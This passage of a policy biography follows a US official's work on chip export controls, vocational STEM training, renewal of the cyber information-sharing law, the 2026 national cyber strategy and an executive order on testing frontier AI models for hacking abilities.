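Supporters reply that the rules need better enforcement. The Berkman Klein Center's *It's Time for the Semiconductor Industry to Step Up* (2025) summarizes an article in which the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-authors say enforcement is the job of chip companies as well as the government. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026) backs a bill that would require ways to check where advanced chips end up after export. Such measures could reduce smuggling, but they can't stop Chinese companies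 from designing their own chips or getting more out of the ones they have, which was Seymour's concern. The controls have probably given the United States some extra time, but it's hard to say how much, because nobody knows how fast China would have advanced without them.

### Technical training without a degree

The October 2022 controls restricted Americans from helping China develop or produce advanced chips. In *Qualified to Compete*, Seymour (2023) took this as a sign that Washington understood the value of skilled workers. She argues that it was still failing to develop its own, and she blames a bias toward four-year degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

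She notes that 62% of Americans over 25 had no bachelor's degree in 2021. She counts 27 million people as untapped talent, including veterans, caregivers and people who move for a partner's job. Cybersecurity alone was short of 700,000 workers. She also cites a CSET estimate that China would produce almost twice as many STEM PhDs as the United States by 2025.

Some of her other figures are weaker. She writes that the United States "now" ranks 38th of 71 countries in mathematics and 24th in science, but those rankings come from 2015 tests of 15-year-olds. She quotes a Pentagon report that says Americans make up barely 21% of computer science students at US universities. That is plausible for full-time graduate students, but most computer science undergraduates are American. She also says that 85% of STEM jobs "are expected to come into existence by 2030", which is hard to reconcile with her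 own figure of a little over 500,000 new computer jobs during the decade. Her general case for more training doesn't depend on these numbers.

Seymour wants to expand three kinds of training. Micro-credentials are short courses in a specific skill, open to people of any age and lasting from a few weeks to several semesters. Apprenticeships, which she wants to extend from the trades to entry-level STEM jobs, give people practical experience and teach them to communicate and work in teams. Dual enrollment lets high school students take university courses, so their schools need fewer specialist teachers while about 52,000 teaching jobs are unfilled.

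She asks the White House to update its STEM education strategy, which dated from 2018. She wants Congress to create a national program of paid technology apprenticeships, which states would run and finance with participating companies. She says the program should guarantee participants a job but doesn't say who would provide it. She also wants Congress to fund tools such as online courses, virtual reality training and digital records of people's skills, and to order a study of how new technology will affect blue-collar workers.

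James Joyner, who teaches at college level, mostly agreed with her in his Outside the Beltway post. But he called the 62% figure "both true and misleading", because the share of Americans with degrees had risen for decades. In 1970, 14% of men and 8% of women had a degree, compared with 37% and 39% when he wrote. He also doubted that everyone without a degree could do STEM work or wanted to. He thought the plan would do more for STEM workers whose careers had suffered from rapid change than for people such as Amazon warehouse staff.

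The rising share of graduates doesn't weaken Seymour's argument much. By Joyner's figures, 54% of even the women aged 25 to 34 had no degree, so there are still plenty of people to train. His doubt about ability and interest is harder to answer, because Seymour doesn't estimate how many of the 27 million could do technical work or would want to. A university administrator commented on his post that someone taking a three-course micro-credential might first need two more courses to catch up on mathematics or writing.

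Seymour's remedies also address only part of her evidence. Short courses and apprenticeships can train chip factory technicians and cybersecurity staff, but they won't produce the PhDs that much of her comparison with China depends on. Immigration could supply more researchers sooner, but none of her four proposals deals with it, although she acknowledges that the United States has benefited from foreign talent. Immigration would be less helpful to the defense companies she worries about, because they need engineers with security clearances, which generally go only to US citizens.

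## AI and cybersecurity policy in Congress and the White House

Seymour worked for elected politicians from mid-2023 to mid-2026. Congressional aides rarely sign their work, and White House officials speak for an administration, so the public record from these years is clearer about the subjects she handled than about her own views on them.

### Legislative work

No biography or press report ties Seymour to a particular Senate bill on AI, quantum technology or semiconductors. INSA credits her with "spearheading key cyber legislation" during her time in the House but doesn't name the bills.

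The best-documented subject is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, whose renewal Seymour discussed with her Democratic counterpart on the July 2025 panel. Anjelica Dortch, of the community bankers' association, later praised Seymour's work on reauthorizing the act but did not say whether Seymour did that work in Congress or at the White House.

The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 to advance a bill by its chairman, Andrew Garbarino of New York, to renew the cyber information-sharing law, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). No source links Seymour to the bill. As a subcommittee staff director, she might well have worked on it, but she may have left for the White House before the vote.

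### The information-sharing law

The 2015 law gives companies legal protection when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or with each other. For example, a bank might discover that attackers are sending its staff malicious emails from a particular internet address. Other banks could block the address if they knew about it. The first bank's lawyers might fear a lawsuit over the disclosure or an antitrust accusation of colluding with competitors, and the law reduces those risks.

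The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since alternated between short renewals and lapses. The latest renewal runs only to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House version of the annual defense bill would extend the law for ten years, but the Senate version would not. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the House provision (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). They argued that AI can now find and exploit software flaws so fast that defenders have much less time to warn one another.

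The main obstacle to a long renewal is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He will support one only with an amendment that bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He accuses the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares the initials CISA with the law, of threatening free speech under President Biden. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, says Paul is confusing the agency with the law. Peters has the stronger argument, because the law protects the exchange of threat data and has little to do with what people post online. Paul's motive may be tactical, since broad support for renewing the law gives him leverage. The Trump administration's own cyber officials have asked for a simple extension.

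It isn't clear how much harm the uncertainty has done. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing. But he thought the law's uncertain status might have discouraged new organizations from starting, an effect that would be hard to measure. He favors a medium-term renewal, which would give lawmakers time to update the law for AI. He wants the updated law to include a definition of distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

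Paul will lose his chairmanship in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Peters is retiring, and his successor as the committee's leading Democrat is uncertain. The next in seniority, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, co-sponsored Peters's bill for a ten-year extension. A long renewal therefore looks more likely in 2027, though Paul could still object as an ordinary senator.

### Seymour's statements for the White House

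Seymour described the administration's plans at two Washington events in early 2026, before it published its national cyber strategy. Reports of both speeches include almost the same sentence about using AI tools to "detect, divert and deceive" attackers. This suggests that she was working from agreed text, and is another reason to treat the statements as her office's policy.

The first event was the 2026 Identity, Authentication, and the Road Ahead Policy Forum, held on a Thursday, probably before the second event on 19 February. Seymour told the audience that the administration would use diplomacy "to promote American AI cybersecurity standards and norms", according to CyberScoop's *US wants to push its view of AI cybersecurity standards* (2026). Items in SC World and FedScoop are based on the same report, so they don't independently confirm it.

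In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration had already promised to advocate American values in international AI governance. The plan did not explicitly mention promoting cybersecurity standards abroad, so Seymour's statement was more specific. If other countries adopted American standards, American companies could sell there without redesigning their products. But other governments also want to shape these standards, and Europe is harder to persuade because it wants to depend less on the United States.

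At the second event, CyberScoop's CyberTalks conference on 19 February, Seymour called for the rapid use of AI in cyber defense but warned that organizations could make themselves more vulnerable "by widening the attack surface", according to *ONCD official says Trump administration aims to bolster AI use for defense* (CyberScoop, 2026). The attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could try to get in. For instance, an AI tool that monitors a hospital's network may need access to the hospital's records and permission to block traffic, and an attacker who took control of the tool would gain both.

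Speed and caution can conflict because an organization goes without a tool while checking it. In the remarks CyberScoop reported, Seymour did not explain how an agency or company should decide when a tool is safe enough to use.

She also promised to counter AI that adversaries use to control or threaten people, and to support "assuring our frontier models", which usually means checking that the most advanced AI systems are secure and work as intended. She didn't specify who would do the checking or whether companies would have to cooperate, which became the main dispute three months later.

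Seymour told the same conference that American responses to foreign attackers would be "linked to adversary actions", meaning that attacks on American networks would have consequences (*Cyber responses will be ‘linked to adversary actions,’ involve industry*, a Nextgov/FCW story in Defense One, 2026). She added that the government would need to coordinate closely with states, local governments and companies, which are often on the front line of defense. It was unclear what companies would do. The National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA and the military's Cyber Command already have legal authority to hack foreign rivals. Private involvement is more controversial because it could escalate a conflict and blur the line between state and private attacks.

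Her last theme was the cyber workforce. The administration wanted to bring together existing training by companies, government, universities, vocational schools and venture capital, and to align courses with job placement. The interest in vocational routes recalls her 2023 article on credentials. One model was Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit that trains young people through boot camp-style classes and exercises. Israel can pick the unit's recruits from people doing compulsory military service. The United States has no such service, so an American version would have to attract volunteers whom private companies also want to hire.

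### The national cyber strategy

The White House released its strategy on 6 March 2026, 15 days after CyberTalks. Lawfare lists the first four of its six pillars as shaping adversary behavior, promoting "common sense" regulation, modernizing and securing federal networks, and securing critical infrastructure. The other two, in the plan Defense One described before the release, were leadership in emerging technologies and a stronger cyber workforce. Seymour's themes in February closely match these pillars.

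The strategy is more aggressive than Seymour's remarks about adversaries. She spoke of a response "linked to adversary actions", which would come after an attack, but the strategy aims to defeat adversaries "before they breach" American networks (quoted in the law firm WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations*, 2026). It also goes well beyond the coordination she had described by promising companies incentives to "identify and disrupt adversary networks", as The National (2026) reported. WilmerHale expects the policy to bring companies more government contracts but also serious risks.

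Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, defended the approach as deterrence. He argued in GovCIO Media's *U.S. Cyber Strategy Aims to Reset Adversaries' Risk Calculus Amid Iran Threats* that foreign governments avoid threatening American infrastructure with physical attacks because they expect a dramatic response, and that they should expect the same in cyberspace. The analogy is imperfect because missiles are usually easy to trace, while hackers can work through other people's computers, so a government may not know whom to punish. A company that disrupted the wrong machine could harm an innocent owner.

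Critics found the document thin. *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, counts four pages of substance, about one-seventh the length of the Biden administration's 2023 strategy. Cairncross called the Trump strategy a high-level statement of intent, with detailed actions to follow. That is a fair defense of its brevity, but it means the strategy's value depends on those actions.

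Lawfare raised a more serious objection, arguing that the administration's conduct over the previous year had undermined most of the strategy's goals apart from offensive action. After Seymour's speech on the workforce, CyberScoop noted that the administration had shed staff at major cyber agencies. By October, Daniel was seeing fewer alerts from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and he noted that NIST had begun to provide context for only some of the software flaws it tracks. He blamed both changes on lower staffing and funding, which supports Lawfare's criticism.

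ONCD drafted the strategy, but no source attributes a particular passage to Seymour.

### The shelved AI executive order

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find complex software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them. By early June the company had reported finding thousands of them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The White House drafted an executive order in response to the growing danger. Some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", but the draft explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

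On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited the leaders of five technology companies to a signing ceremony the next day, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). It canceled the event after overnight lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft order as something "doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want a regulatory "blocker" to endanger the American lead over China, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

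A week later, Nextgov/FCW reported that Seymour would soon leave. It also reported that ONCD had been seeking a leading role in AI and cybersecurity policy, while people in industry and government increasingly doubted that the office's leaders could respond effectively to AI models with dangerous hacking abilities. The report didn't name these critics or describe a specific failure, and it didn't attribute the doubts to anything Seymour had done or connect her departure with the order. In the same story, Dortch called her "one of the nation's top national security policy executives" and credited her with bringing industry's views into cyber policy.

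The order returned within days. Trump signed it on 2 June as White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409. The text was "nearly identical" to a draft leaked in May, as Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted. It requires agencies to strengthen their own defenses and sets up a clearinghouse through which government and industry can find and fix software flaws. It also creates a voluntary process for advanced models:

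1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities.
2. Developers can work with the government to find out whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final decision.
3. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

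The case for the order is that defenders need a head start. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs a water system, the system's operator should have time to fix them before attackers get a model that can do the same. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, called the voluntary framework a workable starting point.

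Opponents in industry feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, pointed out that the government would still decide which models the framework covered. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order's voluntary nature a "continuing fiction". The ban on mandatory licensing only partly addresses this fear, because a future president could issue a different order and a company that sells to the government may feel unable to refuse its requests.

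Senator Bernie Sanders had the opposite complaint, that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* partly supports this view. Most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models for national security risks before release, so the order mainly extended an existing practice to more agencies. If that is right, both the fear of overregulation and the hope of much greater safety were exaggerated. But the shorter review period was a real concession, because it would give the government less time to find problems.

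The lobbying therefore delayed the order by 12 days and cut the review period by two-thirds, but left most of the text intact. Cooksey judged that Sacks had won the battle over the delay and "lost the war". The order also did not give ONCD the leading role it had sought. The Treasury Department heads the clearinghouse and the NSA decides which models are covered. Both consult several officials, including the national cyber director.

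### Changes of leadership at ONCD

Cairncross remained in charge for almost six months after the report of Seymour's departure. On 10 September he argued that AI was exposing old security flaws more than creating new ones, which made basic precautions critical (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). On 1 October he warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry (Starks, 2026, *Government-industry collaboration vital to managing AI risks, competition with nations*).

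News of Cairncross's exit broke on 19 November, and accounts of the reason differ. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Trump's cyber chief is leaving before Democrats take over the Senate*, reported that he was stepping down to give Trump time to get a successor confirmed before January. Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, wrote that he had lost favor after clashing with other officials over AI security. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, wrote that Trump's aide Stephen Miller had reportedly pushed for his removal, arguing that he lacked the credentials for the job. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kirsten Davies replaces Cairncross as US national cyber director*, quoted a source who described the exit as a firing that Trump "fully supported".

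These accounts are partly compatible because officials who wanted Cairncross out also had a reason to act while Republicans still controlled the Senate. Geller's version suggests that the conflict over AI security continued long after Trump signed the order.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over as acting national cyber director. Within days Trump chose her as his nominee for the permanent job, Starks (2026) reported on 23 November in *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, will also run ONCD until the Senate confirms her, according to Isenstadt and Curi (2026) in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*.
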